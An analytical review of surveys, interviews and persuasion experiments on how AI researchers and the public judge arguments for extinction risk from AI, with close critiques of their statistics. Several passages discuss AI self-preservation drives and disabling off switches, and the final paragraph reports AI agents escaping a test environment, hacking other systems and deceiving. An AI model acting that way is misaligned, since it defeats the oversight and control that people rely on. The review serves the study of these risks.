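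Of the 95 researchers who responded to the point about intentions, 55 called it valid at some stage of the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some stage, so at least 18 said both. Of the 91 who responded to the point about shutdown, 55 called it valid at some stage. The published totals count anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the point, which makes the researchers look more settled than they were.

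People who rejected the point about intentions often said that engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them before release. Some said that humans have the same problem with each other. Those who rejected the point about shutdown most often said that nobody would give a system such a target, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. About a fifth of all interviewees thought AI with general human abilities would never arrive, usually because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT was released, so this objection has probably lost supporters since.

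### Sorting the objections

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already compiled a much longer list. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections into six categories, and most of what Gates heard fits into one of them.

| Category | Examples from Yampolskiy | Similar objections in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away; something else matters more | Other large risks are more dangerous (11 people) |
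| Technical | We can turn it off; a drive for self-preservation has to be programmed in | Nobody will design such a target; people will supervise it |
| AI safety | Nobody can do useful safety work yet | We need to know what type of AI it will be (7 people) |
| Ethical | Malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans; let the smarter beings win | Misuse by people is the bigger problem (17 people) |
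| Biased | Safety researchers don't write code; safety work slows research down | None of the common ones |
| Miscellaneous | The problem will solve itself; regulation will prevent it | Normal development will solve it |

Only some of these objections deny the danger. For example, someone who wants smarter beings to replace humanity may fully expect human extinction. The technical objections threaten the argument more, because if one is right, a step in the argument fails.

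The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made one of the best-known objections. He argues that people want resources and influence because evolution built those drives into them, and that engineers have no reason to build them into machines. To make a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a coffee, he says, engineers would have to be brilliant at giving it goals but stupid enough to leave out obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy replies that research indicates such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons, even if nobody programs them in. Thorstad found such arguments insufficient, so the objection remains open.

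*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They were still divided on whether AI systems will design ever better successors, how soon that might happen, and how dangerous it would be.

Yampolskiy is not neutral about the objections he classifies. He compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change, and writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, though Thorstad has done so. A longer survey with the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it has no category for correct objections.

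Yampolskiy recommends education as a remedy for scepticism about AI risk. In 2009 a panel of AI experts doubted that humans would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It also recommended education, but to teach people how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

### Two clusters of belief

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested whether sceptical researchers know the arguments. Field used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract objections from 42 interviews by Gates, and turned the main ones into nine survey statements. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of them NeurIPS authors. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

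In the survey, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table lists shortened versions of eight of the nine statements. The last three columns show average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
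| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
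| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Since 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated, at least about 20% must have agreed with both. They may think the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest. Almost as many must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to worry about, which is harder to explain. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as those caused by misuse of present systems. "Catastrophic" also needn't mean extinction, so we can't tell from the 77% how many take extinction seriously.

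Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people who think AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect AIs to develop self-preservation drives also tend to think researchers should be concerned.

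These clusters of beliefs don't show that researchers fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if researchers were spread evenly from one view to the other, with most somewhere in the middle. Still, the clusters help explain why arguments about a single objection often make no progress. Someone who pictures AI as ordinary software sees the off switch as an obvious answer, while someone who pictures something more like a new species thinks the AI would obviously disable it.

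### Whether sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the argument

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Carlsmith's argument and most others for extinction risk rely on it.

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the paper's results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The results also show that 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

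People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23), but differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (r² ≈ 0.05).

The difference was larger for the term "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

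Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, researchers should become more concerned as they learn more. But concern could equally be what leads them to learn. A researcher who thinks AGI is two centuries away has less reason to read about how to control it and learn the terms than one who is already worried.

A handful of safety researchers may also have produced much of the correlation. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey. They had chosen to work on the subject, so they knew its vocabulary and were worried. Their average ratings in the table are all multiples of one seventh, rounded (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), which suggests that the sample included only seven safety researchers.

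To see how much seven people could matter, suppose they are among 100 respondents. They score 2.5 points higher than the others on familiarity and 1.7 points lower on "overstated". Among the other 93, familiarity and concern are completely unrelated. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, is 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for "overstated", the correlation across all 100 is

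−(0.07 × 0.93 × 2.5 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.18.

The familiarity figures here are guesses, but they show that seven people could account for most of the −0.23. The result for scalable oversight might hold up better. About 23 in 100 respondents knew that term, and three or four of them thought we can always turn AIs off. Removing seven safety researchers who disagreed would leave three or four out of 16, or about 22%, which is still well below 41%, though the sample is very small.

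Researchers can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew that term.

Gates's interviews offer a useful comparison because only two or three of the 97 people worked on long-term AI safety. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Those who had heard of alignment were slightly more likely to call the point about intentions valid, but 30 of the 55 people who called it valid had never heard of alignment. Many researchers who don't know the literature therefore accept part of the argument once somebody explains it, and if they weren't worried before, it may be because nobody had explained it. This partly supports the idea that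 learning about the risk raises concern, though people can accept one step of the argument without expecting extinction.

### What happened after an explanation

A better test is to give each researcher a randomly chosen passage to read and see whether their answers change. Field did this with four short passages. One, by Stuart Russell, discussed why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. Another, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned mostly about technologies other than AI. A third, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a dramatic near future. The control group read the neutral WIRED article. Everyone rated the nine statements before and after reading.

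Concern rose slightly, but none of the passages had a statistically clear effect. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that the two views of AI are hard to change, and adds that people may be defensive about their beliefs.

The experiment was too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 of the 111 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With so few readers, a passage would have had to move the average by roughly three-quarters of a point or more for the effect to be likely to show up. That is a lot to expect from five minutes of reading, since it is almost half the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated. The 24 people who dropped out may also have been the least patient with the subject. The paper reports the changes by passage, without separating readers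 who began as sceptics from those who were already concerned.

Some readers explained what they disliked. One thought about the argument and rejected it, complaining that the passage extended a trend from a few data points. This reader noted that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which could be a considered judgement or a reaction to the style.

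Gates had far more time with each person. In later interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. This overstates how often people changed their minds, because Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so, especially if they were frustrated. Thirty people said at some point that general AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated in the same conversation when it might.

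Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The question didn't cover which beliefs were affected or in what direction, so a researcher who had found a better reason to reject the argument could also have said yes. About 60% of those who had never called the point about intentions valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. There was no control group, so we can't tell how many would have changed their views anyway. Some may also have said yes out of politeness to someone they had enjoyed talking to.

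Twelve of the 82 said the interview had led them to do something new in their work. None of these 12 were among the 13 people who had told Gates during the interview that they might be interested in working on long-term safety.

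## Experiments in which people read an argument for AI risk

In the reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only about 22 researchers read each passage. Experiments on people outside AI research have had hundreds or thousands of participants, and in most of them people became slightly more worried after reading an argument for AI risk. In the experiments that measured concern on a ten-point scale, the average rise was between 0.5 and 1.5 points. None of these experiments has separate results for people who initially thought the idea ridiculous.

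### Four essays on a blog

In September 2016 Scott Alexander was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wondered whether somebody had already written a better one. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay about AI risk and answer some questions. He especially welcomed "people who think it's stupid or don't care about it".

In Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), about 3,000 people each read one of five essays, and the last digit of their birth date determined which one. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous: a long piece from the blog Wait But Why, a draft by Alexander, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a computer simulation, and its readers were the control group. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were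 fairly sure who wrote theirs. Seventy per cent said they finished their essay.

The main question, which Alexander chose beforehand, was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. The four essays about AI didn't differ significantly from one another, but together they raised concern significantly more than the control essay. A month later, concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, which left roughly two-thirds of the effect.

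Alexander doesn't say whether the 0.5-point rise includes the control group. If it does, and the control readers didn't change, the other four groups must have risen by about 0.63. But if the control readers rose by 0.3, the others rose by 0.55, and the essays added only 0.25. Alexander reports only that all five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6, so the essay readers and the control group ended less than one point apart.

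Alexander also posted the raw data, and one commenter used them to count how many people had moved in each direction. By this count, between 62% and 64% of those who read an essay about AI became more concerned, but so did 50% of those who read about simulations. If that is right, most of the people who became more concerned might have done so even if they had read nothing about AI risk. But the count is hard to reconcile with Alexander's average. It has about 61% of people across the five groups rising by at least one point and only 5% falling, which would make the average change more than 0.5 points unless the falls were unusually large. The commenter may have counted something other than answers to the main question.

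Politeness could explain part of the rise. Alexander worried that people who remembered their first answer would feel obliged to raise it, so he asked only half the participants for an answer before they read. The two halves responded similarly, which makes this problem less likely. But even participants who hadn't given an earlier answer could tell that the essay was meant to persuade them. One participant admitted feeling that they had to raise their answer somewhat to avoid looking "unacceptably unswayed by argument". Another wondered whether the result would hold if someone less beloved ran the experiment.

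The control essay may itself have lowered readers' concern about AI risk. A sceptic who read it at first mistook it for one of the persuasive essays, and thought the case for AI risk must be weak if this was the best anyone could do. If many control readers reacted this way, comparison with them would have made the persuasive essays look more effective than they were.

### Who the readers were

About 98% of Alexander's participants had already heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Before reading, they rated the likelihood that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile at 6.4 out of 10, and the likelihood that it would then defeat humanity at 6.8. Anyone who found the subject silly would have given much lower ratings.

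Afterwards the two ratings were 6.8 and 7.1. People also thought it slightly more likely that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, and that it would become superintelligent within a year of arriving. Alexander had expected the essays to affect different answers, because they focused on different steps of the argument, but he found little sign of this. He suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised their answers to everything. A commenter proposed that any essay about AI risk would have worked, by keeping the subject in readers' minds. On either explanation, readers may not have been judging the argument step by step.

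There were about 1,000 people with only "a little familiarity" with AI risk, 38% of the total, and their concern rose by 0.8 points. Alexander thought this wasn't very different from the overall 0.5. But if both figures describe the same sample, the better-informed 62% can have risen by only about 0.3, because

0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5.

The people who knew less may therefore have changed their views more than twice as much. They had more room to change, because people who knew little about AI risk also tended to think it less important. But people can know little about a claim without dismissing it, and these people had volunteered to read an essay about it.

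According to the comments, 3,627 people completed the first survey and 2,347 the second, a loss of 35%. This loss could make the effect look more durable than it was, though it can't explain the original 0.5, since participants gave both of those answers on the same day. Suppose 50 of 100 readers raise their answer by one point, and a month later 20 of them have returned to their original answer. The average rise across all 100 is now 0.3. If 15 of those 20 skip the second survey, along with 25 of the readers who never moved, 30 of the remaining 60 are still a point higher. The average rise among those 60 is 0.5, the same as if nobody had gone back.

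Some people may have disliked their essay so much that they never finished the first survey either. One woman stopped reading Cantor's after he described an AI that turns the world into paperclips and told her she must be thinking that an intelligent machine would see how stupid this was. She had grown up on science fiction and had thought no such thing, so she felt patronised. Cantor replied that he expected most readers to make that objection. Most people new to the subject probably do, and answering it can help them, but it can also annoy readers who don't.

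### Ten short arguments and one about music

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, ran a more informal test on the American public in 2024, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. There were ten real arguments and one control, which was introduced as another argument that AI might threaten humanity but contained only the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

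In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. On average, the real arguments raised the probability by about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 people, about 100 raised their probability and 75 lowered it. If everyone who changed their answer had chosen the direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the arguments pushed people upwards.

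The control argument, which was about AI changing music, makes the result look weaker still, because two of the real arguments were worse at raising probabilities. People's ratings of an argument are also a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. The control was rated the third most "compelling", perhaps because it made a good case that AI will change music. Another participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability from 26% to 0%.

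The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, although people who warn about AI often use it. One possible reason is that it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, while the participants had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone who thinks the risk is 24% could sensibly lower their estimate after reading that experts put it at 5%. The same argument might raise the estimate of someone who started at one in a million.

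The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people making catastrophic tools or things changing too fast. Arguments that presented AI systems as dangerous new agents were the next most effective. But only about 45 people read each argument, and perhaps nine of them raised their estimate of the risk while seven lowered it, so the ranking might well be different with another 500 people.

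In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In later rounds without counterarguments, probabilities rose overall. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the difference, and the three-to-one split in the first round is hard to explain by chance. But it compared separate rounds and didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. One commenter suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it. Alexander similarly found, when reading about Velikovsky, that whatever he had read last convinced him.

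Experiments that present only the case for AI risk may overstate the argument's effect in ordinary life, where people often hear a claim and an objection to it together. For example, a newspaper that quotes someone warning of extinction will often quote a critic in the next paragraph.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People using buttons gave much lower probabilities from the start. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. The buttons could also hide a change within one range, such as from 6% to 24%, or exaggerate a small change that crossed into the next range, such as from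 24% to 26%.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested articles and videos, which people are more likely to come across than a philosophical essay. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or a video about the danger from AI, in ten surveys of 50 people each. On average, they put the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

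She also asked them to list three possible causes of extinction, before and after. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of people added AI to their list or moved it higher (40% on average). This mostly measures how readily AI comes to mind, as it is bound to for someone who has just watched a news report about AI and extinction.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, again with 50 people per item, and added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

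| News item | Rise in mean probability (points) | Rise in mean concern (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants placed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The concern figures fit this explanation, but the probabilities don't fit it well. The Fox News video raised the average probability about as much as the item from The Economist did, and Yudkowsky's article raised it by 11 points, while another article in the same magazine raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky's article may have been more frightening or better written, or its 50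 readers may have been easier to convince.

With groups this small, a few people can change the average a lot. If one person in 50 goes from 10% to 90%, the mean rises by 1.6 points even if nobody else changes their answer. The Observatory noticed a sign of this in the results for CNN and the Fox News video, which produced large increases in the mean but some of the smallest increases in the median (the middle person's answer).

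Georgiadis found a rise of 6.8 points, about five times the rise that AI Impacts found. News items may be more persuasive than short summaries of arguments, and her participants started from a lower average. The questions also differed: hers was about extinction within a century, while AI Impacts also counted substantial disempowerment and set no time limit. But neither of the Observatory's experiments had a control group, so we can't tell how much of the increase was a demand effect or would have appeared after a news item on an unrelated topic such as music.

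Neither experiment followed people after the survey. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, a slightly smaller share than Alexander found after a month.

### Headlines with a proper control group

Hoes and Gilardi avoided several of these problems in their experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms. They recruited 10,800 people in three rounds between February and June 2024 and randomly assigned them to groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the comparison.

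The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing such catastrophes, though the answer format made a difference, as with AI Impacts. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first round and 0.25 in the third. The third round also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by only 0.31, and that rise was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

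Reading five headlines produced a rise of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, and in Alexander's experiment reading an entire essay produced a rise of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rise is about 6% of the length of its scale. The questions and participants were too different for a fair comparison, and Alexander's readers already knew most of what was in the essays. Still, the similar results fit the suggestion that merely raising the subject causes much of the change, since headlines contain hardly any argument.

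Hoes and Gilardi also found that their first question mixed capability with likelihood. It asked people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but someone might think AI capable of ending humanity and still very unlikely to do it. Later rounds asked about the two separately, and the clear and repeated effect of the existential headlines was on perceived capability. Seeing AI as more capable may be a step towards expecting extinction, but people can do the first without the second.

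### What an average can hide

An average alone doesn't show whether reading an argument changes dismissive people's minds. An average rise of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that one reader in six moved by three points and the rest didn't move. Nobody can move by half a point on a scale of whole numbers, but many other patterns give the same average rise. Here are four that could occur among 600 readers.

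| What happens | Total change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 300 rise by one point | 300 | 0.5 |
| 100 rise by three points | 300 | 0.5 |
| 200 rise by three points and 100 fall by three | 300 | 0.5 |
| 60 who began at 1 rise by five points | 300 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the essay slightly changed the views of half its readers. In the third, it made one reader in six considerably less worried. In the last, it affected only the most dismissive readers, who are now at 6. The difference matters to someone choosing an essay to send to a sceptical friend. Alexander mentions readers whose concern rose by three points or more, so at least some of his average came from large changes.

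The small average in the AI Impacts test could also conceal large changes. Suppose the 15% who went down fell by 10 points each. For the overall average to be 1.3, the 20% who went up must have risen by 14 points each:

0.20 × 14 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.3.

That would mean a third of the participants changed their estimates a good deal, though they may have been clicking carelessly rather than thinking.

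A ten-point scale can also miss the change that matters most in a dismissive person. One of Alexander's readers asked whether a 1, for "very unlikely", meant 8%, 1%, or one in ten thousand. Someone who raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in a hundred after reading an essay has raised it 10,000-fold, and she may now think the subject is worth some of her time. But she might still circle 1, because 1% is very unlikely, and the researcher would then record no change.

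People can also believe that AI is dangerous without being very concerned about it. According to another commenter, four of Alexander's participants gave the maximum score to human-level AI arriving this century, to it turning hostile and to it winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They may have thought that other people were dealing with the problem, or that nothing could be done.

A study on other subjects shows how researchers could examine more than the average effect. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. The story was about cuts to science funding delaying their medical care in the first experiment, and a cyberattack on satellites in the second. Control groups read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.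 The 1,007 people in the first experiment and 894 in the second then said how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of policies on it.

Writing their own story instead of reading the expert's made the science-funding issue feel closer to people by 0.36 standard deviations and raised their support for funding by 0.16. Among the 488 people who said they knew little about science funding, the increases were 0.55 and 0.32. Among the rest, writing a story barely affected support.

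Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared the groups at different points of the scale. In effect, they ranked the people in each group from those who felt least close to the issue to those who felt closest, then compared people at the same position in each ranking, such as a tenth of the way up or in the middle. In both experiments, the differences between those who wrote their own story and a control group were generally largest near the bottom. Fewer of those who had written their own story felt that the issue had very little to do with them. The same pattern in a reading experiment on extinction would suggest that the argument was reducing outright dismissal, even if the average moved only slightly.

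That would only be suggestive, because this method compares groups rather than following individuals, and the people who give the lowest answers afterwards may not be the ones who started with them. To follow dismissive readers, researchers have to ask for everyone's opinion first and then report on those who gave the lowest answers. Hoes and Gilardi's published account compares groups only after the headlines, so it can't identify the people who had been dismissive. Alexander, AI Impacts and the Observatory did ask beforehand, though Alexander asked only half his readers. None of them breaks down the results by starting answer, but Alexander and AI Impacts have published their data, so somebody could still do that analysis.

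Measuring how the argument affects dismissive people also requires the control groups, because people who give very low answers tend to give higher ones next time, whatever they read in between. Suppose 300 people are all mildly unconcerned but answer carelessly, so that each time they are equally likely to say 1, 2 or 3. About 100 of them say 1 at first, and a researcher labels them dismissive. When those 100 are asked again, their answers average about 2, so they seem to have become a point more concerned without reading anything. The fair comparison is between dismissive people who read the argument and equally dismissive people who read about something else.

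### Whole books and long scenarios

There seems to be no published randomised trial of how people respond to reading a whole book about extinction risk from AI, or a long scenario such as *AI 2027*, a story of rapidly advancing AI published online in 2025. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that doesn't show the effect of reading it. Readers often say that such works changed their minds, but we don't hear nearly as much from people who gave up early.

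We can't tell from experiments with shorter texts how well a book would persuade people. The Observatory found that longer articles tended to do better, with exceptions. In Alexander's experiment, Cantor's essay was only about a fifth as long as the others, by his estimate, and didn't do significantly worse when readers were tested the same day. Its effect faded more over the following month, but Alexander attributed that to chance. A book has room to answer more objections, but it also gives readers more to object to and many more opportunities to stop reading.

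A trial would be hard, though not impossible, to interpret if many people didn't finish the book. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people about AI and mail the book to 500 of them, chosen at random. Only 100 finish it, and it raises their concern by two points. The average for all 500 rises by 0.4 points, so the book looks about as effective as a blog post.

It is safer to compare everyone who was sent the book with everyone who wasn't than to compare only the 100 who finished with the people who got no book. Anyone who finishes a book with that title was probably already more open to its message. Dividing the difference between the full groups by the share who finished gives 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 points. This is the true effect on those who finished if the book had no effect on the people who left it unread or gave up partway.

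Even this would reveal little about dismissive people, because most of them would be among the 400 who didn't finish. Researchers could get more sceptics to finish by paying them to read the whole book and testing them on its contents. This would show how the book affects sceptics who are paid to read it, but researchers would still have to find out whether sceptics ever read it without being paid.

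## Tests of extinction messages against messages about nearer harms

Most people will never read a book about extinction risk, so campaigners have to decide what to tell them in a sentence or two. Some think a warning should begin with harms people already worry about, such as lost jobs. Others think anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should say so plainly. Both camps cite evidence, but the two camps have measured different things in different audiences.

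### Eighteen messages compared

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. Its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act. In October 2025 they had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

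Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Each message appeared about three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A message's score rose when people picked it as the most compelling and fell when they picked it as the least, so a score of zero means that the two happened equally often.

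Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked messages on the other three themes as worst more often than as best, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

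This method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if they all work. Suppose Helen would sign a petition after reading any of four messages, and Tom wouldn't sign after reading any of them. Both pick the message about jobs as the best and the one about extinction as the worst, so their answers are identical even though the extinction message would have persuaded Helen to sign.

The test didn't measure belief or action either. Participants didn't say how likely they thought extinction was, before or after, so we can't tell how many found the idea ridiculous. The test recorded which messages people found compelling, which can be a poor guide to their effect, as AI Impacts discovered when its participants rated an argument about music highly. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.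 The winning theme may therefore produce fewer petitions and protests than its score suggests.

Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners could say about a theme. Mental health would have scored about zero without one unpopular message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Different messages about extinction might also have scored higher. But the researchers varied the style within each theme, and theme mattered more than style, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

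### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. They admit that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", because they have no experiments showing that any of the three makes the messages weaker.

One explanation is that people avoid reminders of their own death. This relies on terror management theory, which did badly in the large replication by 21 laboratories. The explanation also fits the results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction bring mass death to mind at least as readily as AI does, yet messages about these weapons did better than messages about inequality and mental health. When focus groups discussed children, they kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Even if people avoid only thoughts of their own death, the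 messages about weapons of mass destruction should still have put them off.

A study of 1,200 Americans for an Oxford master's degree also counts against this explanation. According to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, fear was one of the key factors in making people see AI as risky, and a major reason they supported a pause in AI development. Conveying that regulation would work seemed even more important than fear for winning support for regulation.

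Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Suppose the longest job an AI system can do alone would take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. After five years, the system can do a job that would take a person 1,024 hours, about half a working year. Someone who assumes the length grows by one hour every six months would expect only 11 hours. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. The paper suggests that the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, so people dismiss them more easily.

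The bias may well have that effect on readers who accept the trend. But many sceptics doubt that the trend will continue, so they could do the multiplication correctly and still reject the conclusion. The bias also explains little about this test, because readers can judge a one-sentence message without extrapolating.

The last explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The test didn't measure memory, so this explanation assumes the effect also applies to what people find compelling. It also doesn't easily explain why people over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages on jobs and children. Many of them have presumably retired, and they seem to have been thinking of their families. Even people without children ranked the children theme second.

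People may worry more about harms they can picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims did so significantly more than stories with statistics, and readers' ratings of the stories' vividness accounted for the difference. Warnings about extinction are abstract in the same way as the statistics, because they concern eight billion people without identifying any of them.

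People may find extinction messages less compelling simply because they think extinction is unlikely. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones, such as misinformation and job losses. Someone who thinks AI has a 60% chance of taking her job and a 2% chance of ending humanity may reasonably pick the message about jobs. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask people for their probabilities first, then see whether those who expect extinction also rank the extinction messages last.

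### What has changed since the test

The paper, published in November 2025, stated that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. It cited Google searches as further support. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS published its statement in May 2023 but remained rare, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news of Adam Raine's suicide. The statement about concern is now outdated, since polls from 2026 show that more Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction and that liberals have become more worried it will end humanity. The paper's point about priorities has held up better, since far more voters in the poll by The Argument thought extinction likely than ranked AI among their top two issues.

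*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion even though its subject was mass death. The paper acknowledges that this is a difficult case for its theory, but argues that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, a real AI incident should make warnings about AI more persuasive too.

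In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious more or less tested this by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, and it failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. The full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out before the August round, and Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.

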